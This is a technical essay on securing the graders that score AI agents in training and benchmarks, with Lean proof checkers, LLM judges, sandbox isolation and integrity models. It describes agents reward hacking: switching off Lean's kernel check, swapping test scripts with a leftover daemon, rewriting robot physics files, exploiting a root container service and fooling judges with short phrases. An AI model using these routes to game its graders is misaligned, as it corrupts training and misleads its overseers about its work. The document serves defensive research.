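Formal mathematics is the best example of a small TCB. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write a theorem and its proof in a language precise enough for software to check every step. The component that does the final checking is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system kernel. A language model and any amount of automation may have helped find the proof, but the kernel rechecks the result without relying on them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion and concludes that a reviewer need only ask whether the proof checked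 and whether the statement is the intended one.

Another advantage is that one checker serves every task. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks models to prove or disprove conjectures from 68 open problems, and the same kernel checks all the answers. An earlier benchmark of open problems needed a separate verification program for each problem, which makes the TCB grow with the number of tasks. In July 2026 its maintainers removed two problems because their verification programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

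#### Judging a proof from an untrusted author

Lean's kernel isn't enough if a proof's author may be hostile, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. One partial defense is lean4checker, which replays compiled Lean through the kernel from a clean start. This certifies only that the compiled material is sound, so a valid proof of some other theorem would pass (*OEIS Open*, 2026). SafeVerify also requires the submission to prove the target statement and to use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify does not stop code that attacks the file system during compilation.

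A faster check can rely on more assumptions. *AXLE* (2026) describes a proof-checking service that assumes every declaration entered Lean through the kernel. The service therefore accepts a submission that uses Lean's programming features to insert a "proof" of `False` without a kernel check, and any other theorem can be derived from `False`. Replaying the declarations through a fresh kernel detects the invalid proof.

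Comparator, a judge from the organisation that develops Lean, covers more of the route:

1. It compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately, each in an operating-system sandbox, and exports the results.
2. It checks that every declaration used in the statement is the same in both.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It replays the submission through the kernel.

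Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, since a malformed file could compromise the program that reads it. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, states the assumptions behind its guarantee, which is unusual for a grader. The person running the tool must control the statement and its imports, must not have compiled the submission beforehand, and must not run the tool with administrator rights. The guarantee also assumes that the sandbox and the kernel work correctly.

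Adamczewski and Bloom put Comparator in its own container with a clean copy of Lean. The agent can modify the Lean installation in its own container without affecting Comparator, because only the agent's source text leaves that container. They list the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as the components that must still be trusted.

#### When the settings travel with the submission

The theorem-proving exploit that Zheng and colleagues analysed shows why the replay matters. The agent's patch set `debug.skipKernelTC`, an option that makes Lean skip the kernel's check. The grader's separate environment had a clean shell, clean libraries and a clean copy of Lean, but the rebuild took the checker's settings from the submitted source. An inventory that counts settings as components would have shown that the submission contained a setting that decides the verdict.

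The same agent also tried to edit a stored build cache, but the isolation kept that edit from reaching the grader because it was not part of the patch. Rejecting patches that mention the option would close only the route this agent used. Comparator's replay removes the dependence because it ignores whatever happened during the agent's compilation and runs the kernel itself.

The theorem statement stays in the TCB whatever the checker does. In the Avalon-M1 run, one proof checker compared only the types of definitions, so an agent could have rewritten their contents and changed what the theorem meant. Comparator checks the contents, but some tasks deliberately leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a task asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting "true" or "false". A solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself.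 According to the documentation, such answers always need a separate review, possibly by a person.

#### Bugs in the small part

Even a small kernel can have bugs. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to find one that let a hostile program make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect Comparator.

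On 25 July, somebody published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, before a reader traced it to a kernel bug three days later. The release notes from Lean (2026) say that nanoda did not have the same bug, but that one proof can exploit a bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in the second checker. Running both checkers therefore protects the verdict only if at least one has no exploitable bugs. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expected more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

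In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported a fault in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, which he had found with internal models. An OpenAI agent then used the fault to build two different proofs of `False`. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a bogus proof based on another fault that Lean's developers fixed in the same release. The release notes from Lean (2026) also list problems in software the kernel depends on. A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and an attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to prove `False`. Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, could return wrong results. The runtime and the arithmetic library therefore belong in the inventory, even though neither is part of the kernel's logic.

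Even software that displays or passes on the verdict can matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that received Lean's usual check marks. The flaw was in a low-level string-slicing function outside the kernel.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three ways to gain confidence in a kernel: check its verdicts with an independent verifier, prove the kernel correct, or keep it small enough for people to examine. Lean's developers are investing in independent checkers. In late November 2026, a public comparison hosted by Lean tested 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program, on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, while several others accepted at least one. The suite contains only known attacks, so a checker that rejects every proof in it could still have undiscovered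 bugs.

Proving a kernel correct gives a much stronger result, but it takes a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose roughly 8,700 lines of C Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved correct against a formal specification in 2009. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. It took roughly 20 person-years, about 11 for seL4 itself and the rest for reusable tools. Excluding the tools, that is some 800 lines per person-year. At that rate, nobody will verify the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel under an ordinary container, but a short program that compares an answer with `"ace"` and writes a number could be verified.

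A grader used in training also has to be fast, because it judges many thousands of attempts. In the same public comparison, the official kernel needed the equivalent of 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, while the fastest entry needed about one. According to a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Comparator's present setup isn't built for use during training. One suggestion there is to accept theorems from trusted libraries as axioms and skip their proofs. That saves time, but the TCB then also includes whoever checked the library and whatever stored the result.

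### A language model as the judge

Many programming tasks have no formal statement, and tests may miss what matters most about the work. A database migration can pass every test and still permanently delete records. The grader for such tasks is often a language model, which is the worst case for the TCB because nobody can inspect its billions of learned parameters line by line and there is no specification to prove it correct against. The model also receives the agent's writing in the same stream of text as its own instructions.

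Very little text can mislead a judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues studied models that compare a response with a reference answer. These judges often accepted responses that contained no answer, only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers discovered the weakness during reinforcement learning, when a policy stopped solving problems and produced short openings like these because the judge rewarded them. Newer judges may well resist these phrases, but the policy found the weakness without anyone pointing it out, and a policy trained against a newer judge would search for that judge's weaknesses in the same way.

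Judges also fail in duller ways. Zarov and colleagues fixed language-model graders in 11 environments, where the problems included replies without a verdict, timeouts, inputs that were too long, and re-grading without a limit. Repeated grading is risky because errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly passes a bad answer with probability $e$, independently each time, the chance of at least one pass in $n$ gradings is

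$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 5% and independent errors, the chance of at least one error in 20 gradings is about 64%. The fixes were to have ordinary code decide what it can before calling the model, and to cap the number of retries.

#### The safeguards in sudo L7

The benchmark in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) has 60 software-engineering tasks, graded by a language-model judge, GPT-6 Sol, that works in the agent's own container. The judge reads the transcript, runs the code and decides on each item of a hidden list of criteria. It can therefore detect a false claim in the agent's final report, which a test suite would miss, but it is also exposed to everything the agent left behind.

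Several safeguards limit what the agent can prepare in advance. The benchmark adds the list of criteria to the container only after the agent has finished. It stops leftover processes before grading and again later. The judge ignores instruction files in the workspace, which programming agents would normally read and follow. Tags separate test output from the grading prompt, so that text imitating the prompt has less effect. The benchmark records the agent's changes without relying on the repository's own version-control settings, because an agent could use those to hide an edit.

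Other measures protect the verdict. The test results go to the judge as evidence and do not set the score directly, so a rewritten test suite is visible alongside its output. The benchmark takes the grade from the judge's output instead of from a file the agent could have written. It also compares the hash of the judge's program with that of the official release and records warning signs, such as altered system packages or a reward file that existed before grading.

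Zarov and colleagues' argument about circular checking applies to some of these measures. If a program in the agent's container computes the hash, an agent with enough permissions can falsify it. Even if the judge program is genuine, altered tools around it can give it false information. The warning signs help only if someone acts on them before using the grade. These measures seem reasonable for a benchmark that people can review afterwards. In training, the next update may follow within minutes, so the judge would be safer in a separate environment, with a copy of the work to inspect.

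Heiner and colleagues also compared three candidate judges with software engineers. On 293 verdicts from five tasks, each judge agreed with a reference engineer 85% to 86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. When choosing the better of two attempts, the judges matched the reference engineer on 14, 13 and 9 of 15 pairs. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Sol, was not among the three. Where all three judges agreed on a verdict, the engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

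Even perfect agreement in such a study would be weak evidence that the judge is reliable in training. The engineers disagreed with each other about as often as with the judge, but nobody was optimizing the attempts to exploit those disagreements. In training, a policy is rewarded for every mistake the judge makes in its favour, so its later attempts will concentrate on the cases where the judge is wrong.

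#### Limiting what the judge can grant

A designer who needs a language model can reduce what depends on it. In BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues use models to interpret evidence but keep them outside the TCB. A model's label can flag or qualify a run, but it can't erase or rewrite the events the infrastructure recorded.

A trainer could let tests decide whether an attempt qualifies for a reward and allow a language-model judge only to withhold it. A policy that fooled the judge would then gain no reward beyond what the tests allowed. The judge could still withhold rewards from good work, so its errors would still affect training. This arrangement also requires tests that are informative without the judge, and the tasks that most need a judge often lack them.

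## Checking every route from the policy to the score

Complete mediation requires checking every route by which the agent could affect the verdict. In an operating system, this requirement is demanding but clear, because programs reach files and devices through the kernel, which can check each request against the access matrix. Reward computation is harder to cover, because a series of requests can produce a wrong reward even if the matrix permits each one.

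### A forbidden path made of permitted steps

Suppose the slicing tests run in a fresh container, and the agent has no right to write the reward file. The agent adds a few lines to the interpreter that stop the test runner and write a 1 to that file. The reward then goes wrong in five steps:

1. The agent edits the interpreter's source, which is its job.
2. The framework copies the source to the grader, which is the purpose of the handoff.
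3. The test runner starts the interpreter, because it can't test it otherwise.
4. The interpreter, running with the test runner's rights, writes the reward file.
5. The collector reads the file, as it does after every episode.

A monitor that checks requests one at a time approves all five requests, and the cell for the agent and the reward file stays empty. In security terms, the test runner is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

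Write $x \to y$ if component $x$ can influence component $y$ in one step, and $x \to^{*} y$ if some chain of steps leads from $x$ to $y$. An empty cell in the matrix rules out only $\text{agent} \to \text{reward}$. But the designer can't forbid $\text{agent} \to^{*} \text{reward}$ either, because a reward that the agent had no way to influence would carry no information about its work. One chain has to stay open:

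$$\text{agent} \to \text{candidate} \to \text{verdict} \to \text{reward}.$$

Every chain from the agent to the reward must therefore go through both the declared candidate and the grader's own judgement of it. The five steps above went through the candidate but skipped the judgement.

Permissions also change over time. Hidden tests may be copied into the container only after the agent has stopped. The chain from the policy to the score usually runs through several programs on several machines, so no single kernel can monitor all of it.

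The designer may not know every route. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to plan city districts for the game Civilization VI. It ran as an unprivileged user and could not write to the directory that held the graded output. It found a service that the sandbox provider uses to manage the container, which ran with administrator rights and accepted requests from inside the container without a password. The agent used this service to put its answer in the directory. A validity check in the grader rejected the file, and the reward was 0. The service appears in none of the task's files, so the task's author could not have entered it in an access matrix. Every benchmark that uses the same sandbox configuration has the same route.

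### Six conditions between set-up and release

Zheng and colleagues worked out what needs checking by starting from known ways of cheating. For each one, they reconstructed the path from the agent to the score and identified which boundary had failed to block it. They grouped two failures together only if both broke the same condition and needed the same evidence and the same repair. This gave them six structural conditions, which they call integrity dimensions, spread across the lifecycle from set-up to release.

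| Dimension | Where it applies | How it could fail in the slicing task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: hidden data stays hidden from the agent | Set-up and the agent's work | The container image includes the file that holds `"ace"` |
| Authority: the agent controls nothing that belongs to the grader | The agent's work | The agent replaces the program that runs the tests |
| Handoff: only declared work reaches the grader | Handoff | A build cache that the agent prepared travels along with the source |
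| Reward provenance: the score comes from the grader's output | Reward collection | The collector reads a reward file that the agent left behind |
| Failure handling: an error never counts as success | Outcome computation | The interpreter crashes the test runner, and the missing result counts as a pass |
| Release and reset: nothing protected or left over reaches a later episode | Release and the next set-up | A published log contains `"ace"`, and the agent reads it on its next attempt |

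Reviewers have to judge a seventh dimension, semantic adequacy, because the infrastructure can't settle it. For example, an interpreter with one special rule for `"abcdef"[::2]` satisfies all six conditions in the table.

One condition can hold while another fails. The hidden tests may stay secret even though the agent can rewrite the program that runs them, and an uncompromised collector may pass on the score of a grader that has read a smuggled file. A single exploit can also break several conditions in sequence, so the dimensions describe the individual steps of an exploit rather than the exploit as a whole.

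### Following the agent's influence

BenchShield looks for such chains with taint analysis, which labels data by origin and tracks the labels as the data moves. Before a run, it builds a graph from the task's files and the sandbox configuration. The nodes are files, programs and services, and the edges are operations that one can perform on another, such as reading, writing or delivering. It then follows four labels through the stages of the lifecycle: agent control, protected information, failure, and stale state from earlier runs. A path is a possible exploit if a label reaches a place it must not, for example if protected information reaches the agent or a failure reaches an accepted result.

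In the version of the slicing task where the tests run in the agent's container, suppose the agent can write to the directory that stores the test runner.

1. During the agent's work, the label "agent control" passes to the test runner. The test runner belongs to the grader, so this link breaks the authority condition.
2. During grading, the test runner writes the reward file, and the label passes to the file.
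3. During reward collection, the collector reads the file. Its content now depends on a program under the agent's control, so this link breaks the provenance condition.

The designer could cut this path at the start by making the directory read-only or by running a clean copy of the test runner elsewhere. But moving the tests to a fresh container leaves the five-step path open, because the agent's source still crosses at the handoff. The source also keeps its label, since permission to deliver a file does not make its contents trustworthy. BenchShield removes the label only where a rule extracts or cleans the content. A judge that accepts only one printed string from the interpreter would apply such a rule.

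Zheng and colleagues trace the theorem-proving exploit, in which a patch switched off Lean's proof checker, to a setting that the patch carried through the declared handoff. That setting belonged to the checker, so the patch broke the authority condition. It did not break the provenance condition, since the grader itself produced the score. The fault therefore lies in what the handoff lets through, and locking the reward file would not have prevented the exploit.

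A program that only parses files misses some links, such as a set-up file that happens to contain the answer. BenchShield uses language models to look for these. The models can only add links to the graph, so a mistake may cause a false alarm but can't hide a known path.

A task's files can contain a path that an agent never takes. In the telecom task, one agent built its groups from the visible records while another copied the leaked labels, and both received full reward. BenchShield therefore also records what the agent could see during a run, what it changed, what crossed the handoff, and where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs, some honest and some with a planned exploit. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of them, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It cleared none of the exploit runs but wrongly flagged three honest agents.

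For comparison, a language model classified 40 runs as cheating or not, using only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome. It was right 36% of the time. Guessing would do better, so missing evidence probably doesn't explain all the errors. The model may have used a different definition of cheating than the human annotators did.

The full check, with its language-model auditors, costs $5 to $10 each time, so using it on every episode of a 100,000-episode training run would cost at least $500,000. The structural part uses no language model and finishes in under two minutes, so a trainer could apply it to every episode and run the full check on a sample.

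### Exploits in 456 adjudicated runs

Zheng and colleagues also studied which routes agents took in the 456 runs that they had selected from more than 31,000 public ones. Three annotators reviewed each run, and the corpus contains 419 exploit episodes in total. (Here an episode is one route from an opening to its result, so a run can contain several, and 80 runs did.)

The 69% of runs that contained reward hacking is a share of a selected corpus, not a base rate. Two benchmarks, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, account for 31,482 of the public runs but only 73 of the 456. The other 383 came from public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, so nobody can work out from these counts how often an agent cheats when left to itself.

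The corpus is more useful for the shape of the exploits. In 110 of the 419, the exploit entered through one link and took effect through a different one. The most common combinations were:

| The exploit starts with | It takes effect through | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Control of something that belongs to the grader | A score that did not come from the grader | 24 |
| Control of something that belongs to the grader | An error that counts as a pass | 21 |
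| An undeclared input to the grader | An error that counts as a pass | 13 |

In the 110 chains, leaked hidden data was the first link 69 times and the last link only 4 times. Forged scores and accepted errors together were the first link 5 times and the last link 77 times. So a designer who guards only the reward file protects the last step of a route and leaves the earlier steps open. At least 34 of the chains ended in an accepted error, which the grader's own logic has to prevent.

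Agents usually did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. The openings existed from the start, most often as a file that the grader relied on and the agent could write to. A designer can therefore close many of them before any agent runs, whereas checking only the agent's early behaviour would have revealed little wrong. In training, attempts would probably come earlier, because a policy that has already learned an exploit has less reason to try the task first.

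In 43% of cases the annotators couldn't assign the opening to any of their categories. Roughly half of their notes on these cases describe an agent relying on a feature of the workspace that the grader never used. Another fifth describe a grader that loaded the agent's output with a function such as Python's `pickle.load`, which can run code hidden in the data. An agent can therefore get the grader to run its code by putting it in a file that the task's author might think of as a list of results.

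### Between checking a file and using it

A check shows only what a file contained when the check ran, and the file may change before it is used. Security researchers call this weakness "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in deployed agents, where an agent approves a file or a service's reply and acts on it after somebody has changed it. In reward computation, the agent could change a file after the grader has checked it but before the grader uses it.

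Let $F_t$ be the content of the test file at time $t$, and suppose the grader compares its hash with a known value at time $t_c$:

$$h(F_{t_c}) = h_0.$$

The grader hashes the test file at time $t_c$ and runs it at a later time $t_u$. The hash comparison is informative about the file's contents at $t_u$, written $F_{t_u}$, only if nobody else could write to the file between $t_c$ and $t_u$, or if the grader runs the same copy it hashed. Suppose that in the slicing task 0.2 seconds pass between the check and the run, and that the agent has left a process running that looks for the test file every 0.01 seconds. The process gets about twenty chances to replace the file after the check.

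*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists this attack as "daemon swap", one of eight publicly documented exploits. A background process, called a daemon in Unix, waits until the test script appears and replaces it with a script that writes a passing reward.

Some training systems add the tests only after the agent has finished. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a pipeline that puts a checker into the agent's sandbox once the agent exits, runs it and deletes it. The paper concludes that the agent can't observe its own grader. That is right if every process the agent started has also ended. A process that outlives the agent may be able to read or change the checker while both are in the sandbox.

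One remedy is to stop the agent's leftover processes, as Heiner and colleagues do at three points. Repeating this makes sense because tests usually run the agent's code, which can start new processes. But the remedy works only if every process can be found using tools that the agent may have altered.

It seems safer not to reuse the agent's container for evaluation. SplitBench, the framework of Houlamy and colleagues, looks for changed files only in the directories meant for the agent's work. For the slicing task, this means the interpreter's repository without its test files and build cache. SplitBench lists the changed files with a hash of each one's content, and limits how many files and bytes the list may hold. Only these files go on to evaluation, so a running process can't carry over, and neither can a download program that the agent has replaced elsewhere in the system.

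The component that compiles the list reads files the agent controls, so Houlamy and colleagues assume the agent may have taken it over. Doing so would gain the agent nothing, because a list that passes validation can only describe files the agent could have written anyway.

*Sandman* (2026) describes a similar approach in a sandbox service for production training runs. The trainer extracts the agent's changes as a patch and grades them in a separate environment, a fresh one by default, with the official tests restored. It leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

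A clean environment doesn't help if the candidate tampers with it during grading. In one run that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running motions for a simulated two-legged robot. When the grader ran the program, the program first rewrote the file that describes the robot, reducing the masses almost to zero so that nearly any motion would satisfy the physics checks. While working on the task, the agent had written only to its program and a scratch file. In a complete log of file access, the change to the robot would have appeared as the grader's, because the agent's code was by then running as part of the grading. The agent had also corrected a file path so that the rewriting would work in the grader's environment, so it is hard to believe the change was an accident.

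### What each kind of isolation removes

Sandboxes usually combine several protections, so it is hard to tell which one stops a given exploit. Besides the separate grading environment, Zheng and colleagues assessed five other mechanisms, each used alone, on the same exploits. They counted a task package as closed on a dimension only if the mechanism stopped every exploit in the package that used that dimension.

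| Mechanism, used alone | Effect on the exposed task packages |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | Removes 82% to 95% on observation, authority, handoff and provenance |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Achieves most of the same effect on observation |
| Read-only task files | Removes a third on authority, and only narrows the routes on handoff and provenance |
| Unprivileged user for the agent | Removes about half on observation and on authority |
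| Restricting system calls and special privileges | Removes 2% |
| Blocking outgoing network traffic | Removes 2% |

None of the mechanisms changed failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the grader interprets a result and isolation only controls access.

The 2% for network blocking is probably low because nearly all the exploits in the corpus were local. It doesn't justify dropping the firewall when training tasks have public solutions or agents share a network service. Restricting privileges blocked two packages, both of which were escapes through the container's own management service. An attack of that kind can affect every task on the platform.

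Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks to find out what agents do once a separate environment has closed the usual routes. They moved the grading of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into separate sandboxes and told three models to get the reward without doing the task. An attack counted only if it earned the reward and a language-model judge confirmed that the agent had cheated. For Claude Opus 5, the share of attempts that succeeded was:

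| What the attacker knows | Shared environment | Separate environment |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| The task and eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% |
| The task, the grader's code and the list of transferred files | 99.3% | 96.1% |

Knowing the eight exploits hurt the agents after the move, presumably because most of the exploits need a shared container and the agents spent their attempts on them. But an attacker who could read the grader's code did almost as well as before, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better, going from 82.4% to 89.9%. Separation removed the familiar attacks, but the models found weaknesses in how the grader judged what it received.

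Since the models had instructions to cheat, these numbers measure how often a determined attempt succeeds, not how often a policy would try. The last row is the relevant one for the slicing task, whose threat model assumes that the attacker knows the grading code. A policy that starts in the first row may also move towards the last over thousands of scored attempts, even if it never sees the code.

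Part of the remaining problem was that the framework passed too many of the agent's files to the grader. One task asked for a repair to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The grader had its own clean container, but the framework copied the agent's whole working folder into it, and the agent's version of the tests replaced the real ones. Zeng and colleagues then repaired the tasks through repeated rounds of attack and correction, which lowered Claude Opus 5's rate from 96.1% to 63.1% in the last row. When the corrections could not change the list of transferred files, the rate fell only to 86.6%.

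### Whether one defence closes more than one route

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this with a benchmark in which an agent edits the code that trains and evaluates a small machine-learning model. The agent can cheat by changing the evaluation script or by training the model on the test data. The benchmark has four settings, called trust regimes. A scripted attacker used both methods in 120 episodes per regime for each of two language models, with the same result for both.

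| Regime | Changing the evaluation script works | Using the test data works |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| A clean outside copy of the script computes the score | 0% | 100% |
| The training code can't read the test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Each defence closed its own route and left the other fully open. The experiment's design made this result almost certain, because the script always tries both methods and each defence targets one of them. The experiment confirms that the defences work as intended, but it doesn't test whether a third route exists.

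Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents that were asked only to improve the score, not to cheat. About half of their episodes included a change to the evaluation script, and none included a logged attempt to read the test data during training. The 50% figure calls for some caution because it pools two kinds of agent, one of which may edit the script nearly every time and the other hardly ever. Both language models were also small, with roughly one and seven billion parameters. In these runs, computing the score externally eliminated successful cheating and lengthened the median episode by 25% to 31%.

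The zero for test data is uncertain because the benchmark's mediation is incomplete. The benchmark watches file access from inside the running Python process, and Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that it can miss reads by other programs that the process starts. An agent that opened the test data with an ordinary shell command might therefore escape the log, and probably the block too, since both use the same mechanism.

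There is better evidence from a system for actual training. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, recorded how often agents took shortcuts on repository-repair tasks before any defence was in place:

| Shortcut | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the solution in the repository's history | 4.6% to 20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works, and restore it for grading |
| Editing the test files | 2.4% to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading, and undo changes to them |
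| Downloading the published fix | 1.9% | A firewall, with rules for each phase, that the agent can't modify |

Each of the three defences blocks only its own route. The firewall doesn't hide the history, and clean tests don't stop an agent from copying the fix. Two of the defences also depend on the agent really stopping before grading, because the hidden history and the withheld tests are restored then. Du and colleagues claim to have covered only the failures they saw, not every strategy.

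A single task can have several independent ways to pass without doing the work. One task that Zeng and colleagues examined requires the agent to install and configure a virtual display that offers three screen resolutions. Agents passed the check with empty packages that had the right names, with a dummy process that looked like a display server, and with a fake command that printed the three resolutions. Blocking any one of these could leave the other two open. Separating the grader is also harder here than in the slicing task, because the result is the state of a whole machine, not a file that the framework can copy out. This may partly explain why separation helped less on SETA, the automatically generated collection that this task comes from. With the grader separated, Claude Opus 5, attacking without hints, still succeeded in 62.8% of its attempts on SETA, about twice its rate on Terminal-Bench.

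## Grading work that an adversary wrote

In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, moving the grader to a clean container barely slowed attackers who could read its code, because the grader still had to accept the agent's work in order to grade it. This is the biggest difference between grading and access control, since a monitor that guards a file can refuse an untrusted program and still do its job.

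### A rule that would forbid grading

Early military work on computer security was mostly about keeping secrets. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) is about protecting information from improper changes. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs should be able to read it, but hardly any should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements.

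Biba compares direct and indirect sabotage to two kinds of attack on a person. A direct attack is an assault with a knife, and an indirect one is poison in the victim's food. Preventing both requires keeping dangerous people away from the victim and not hiring them as cooks. In the slicing task, overwriting the reward file is a direct attack. If the test runner starts an interpreter that then attacks the runner, the attack is indirect.

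His best-known policy, called strict integrity, gives every subject and object an integrity level $i$. A subject $s$ may access an object $o$ only under these conditions:

$$\text{to read: } i(s) \le i(o), \qquad\qquad \text{to modify: } i(o) \le i(s).$$

A program may therefore read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and change only data no more trustworthy than itself. Running a program counts as reading it, because the process that runs it must read its instructions.

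Grading can't satisfy both conditions. The grader $g$ has to read the candidate $c$ and write the reward $r$, so

$$i(r) \le i(g) \le i(c).$$

The reward can't be more trustworthy than the agent's code. Biba proves that this holds for any chain of reads and writes, so adding programs between the agent's code and the reward doesn't help. The patch that switched off Lean's proof checker showed that untrusted code can corrupt grading in practice.

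The MITRE report also contains looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy object it has read. A grader that had read the candidate would lose the right to write the reward until it restarted. An auditing variant blocks nothing and records the lowest level of information that could have influenced each object. Under this variant, every reward in a training run would carry the candidate's level, whether or not the agent had cheated.

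Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything and keep its own level if it validates what it reads. A grader could work under this policy, but the access rules would no longer protect it against indirect sabotage, so somebody would have to verify that its validation is sound.

Grading also conflicts with the matching rule for secrets, which forbids a program with access to secret data to write where less trusted programs can read. If the slicing tests use expressions that the agent has not seen, the grader has to give those expressions to the agent's interpreter to run the tests. The grader therefore needs an exception in each direction, one to release a test input and one to accept an answer.

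### Turning untrusted data into valid data

Businesses have the same problem with bookkeeping. A bank has to accept deposit slips that customers filled in, but it must check them before they change the accounts. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, proposed an integrity model for such cases.

The Clark-Wilson model divides data into constrained items, which the system must keep valid, and unconstrained items, which come from outside and could contain anything. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. A procedure that takes unconstrained data must either convert it into valid data or reject it, for every possible value. It must also log enough to reconstruct what it did. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

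For a grader, let $X$ be the set of all byte strings that the agent's code could send and $Y$ the set of well-formed results. The grader needs a procedure

$$V : X \to Y \cup \{\text{reject}\}$$

that reaches one of these outcomes for every $x$ in $X$. Tests on honest submissions give little assurance of this, because an adversary chooses $x$ and will look for the strings that nobody tried. It is easier to make $V$ safe by restricting what it has to handle.

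The input needs a size limit, because otherwise an adversary can keep sending data until the program reading it fills the memory or the disk. Individual values need limits too. In one of the conversions that Houlamy and colleagues made for SplitBench, the judging code used a number reported by the candidate to decide how much memory to allocate, so a message of a few characters could exhaust the host's memory. In response, they put all judging code under a memory limit.

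A strict format makes the meaning of a message unambiguous. The SWE-bench harness grades repairs to Python projects by reading the log of the test run. According to a comment in its code, a patch can print lines that report passing tests. The harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error. SplitBench accepts a single JSON value and checks it against a schema that lists the permitted fields and the limits on each. It uses its own copy of the schema because the candidate could have altered any copy within its reach.

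The grader must parse the agent's work without executing any of it, which rules out functions such as `pickle.load`. If the grader has to run the agent's code, it should do so in an environment where the code can't get a better verdict even by taking over that environment.

The trusted side has to label the results. Suppose the slicing task has one group of tests for ordinary slices and another for negative steps, and each result includes the name of its group. A candidate that can only do ordinary slices could return those correct answers twice, labelling them as negative steps the second time. SplitBench starts the environment for each group and reads the result from it directly, so it can attach the label itself.

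The same caution applies to the values used in a comparison. Suppose the judge asked a candidate interpreter for the length of a string and used the answer to calculate how long a slice should be. The candidate could report a length of zero and an empty slice, and the check would pass. Houlamy and colleagues therefore forbid computing an expected value from anything the candidate reports.

A grader also needs a fixed rule for which failures count as rejections. In SplitBench, a crash, a timeout or a malformed result inside the environment that runs the candidate counts as a wrong answer. If the container software fails, the attempt is invalid and gets no verdict. If a trainer discarded invalid attempts, a policy that could make the container software fail whenever it was about to fail the tests would escape the negative advantage that a wrong answer receives.

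These rules establish only that a result is well formed. The string `"ace"` is equally valid whether the interpreter computed it or a forger typed it in. The judge needs something to compare it with that the adversary can neither read nor change.

### The slicing task in SplitBench

SplitBench separates three activities that most graders combine: working on the solution, running it and judging it. The original slicing test, written in the programming language Go, keeps the inputs, the expected values and the comparisons in one file. That file runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench splits it up as follows:

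1. The agent extends the interpreter in its own container. It can run any expressions it likes, but none of these runs count towards the verdict. A relay and a proxy restrict its network access.
2. When the container has stopped, SplitBench captures the source files that the agent changed as the candidate.
3. SplitBench copies the candidate onto a fresh copy of the task's original image and builds the interpreter there once. It saves the result as a snapshot.
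4. For each case, meaning a test or a group of tests that the benchmark runs together, SplitBench starts a new environment from the snapshot. The Oracle, as the paper calls the outside judge, sends in a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, without their expected values.
5. An adapter, which is a small program inside this environment, runs the interpreter on each expression. It returns the type and value of whatever came out, such as a string with the value `ace`, without checking them.
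6. SplitBench validates this observation against the schema and the size limits.
7. The Oracle compares each value with the expected one, which never left the trusted side.

The expected value can also be an error rather than a string: the expression `"abcdef"[::0]` should produce an error stating that a slice step cannot be 0, and the Oracle checks the message. The conversion groups the task's 12 original tests, with 109 inputs, into four cases. An attempt passes only if every case passes.

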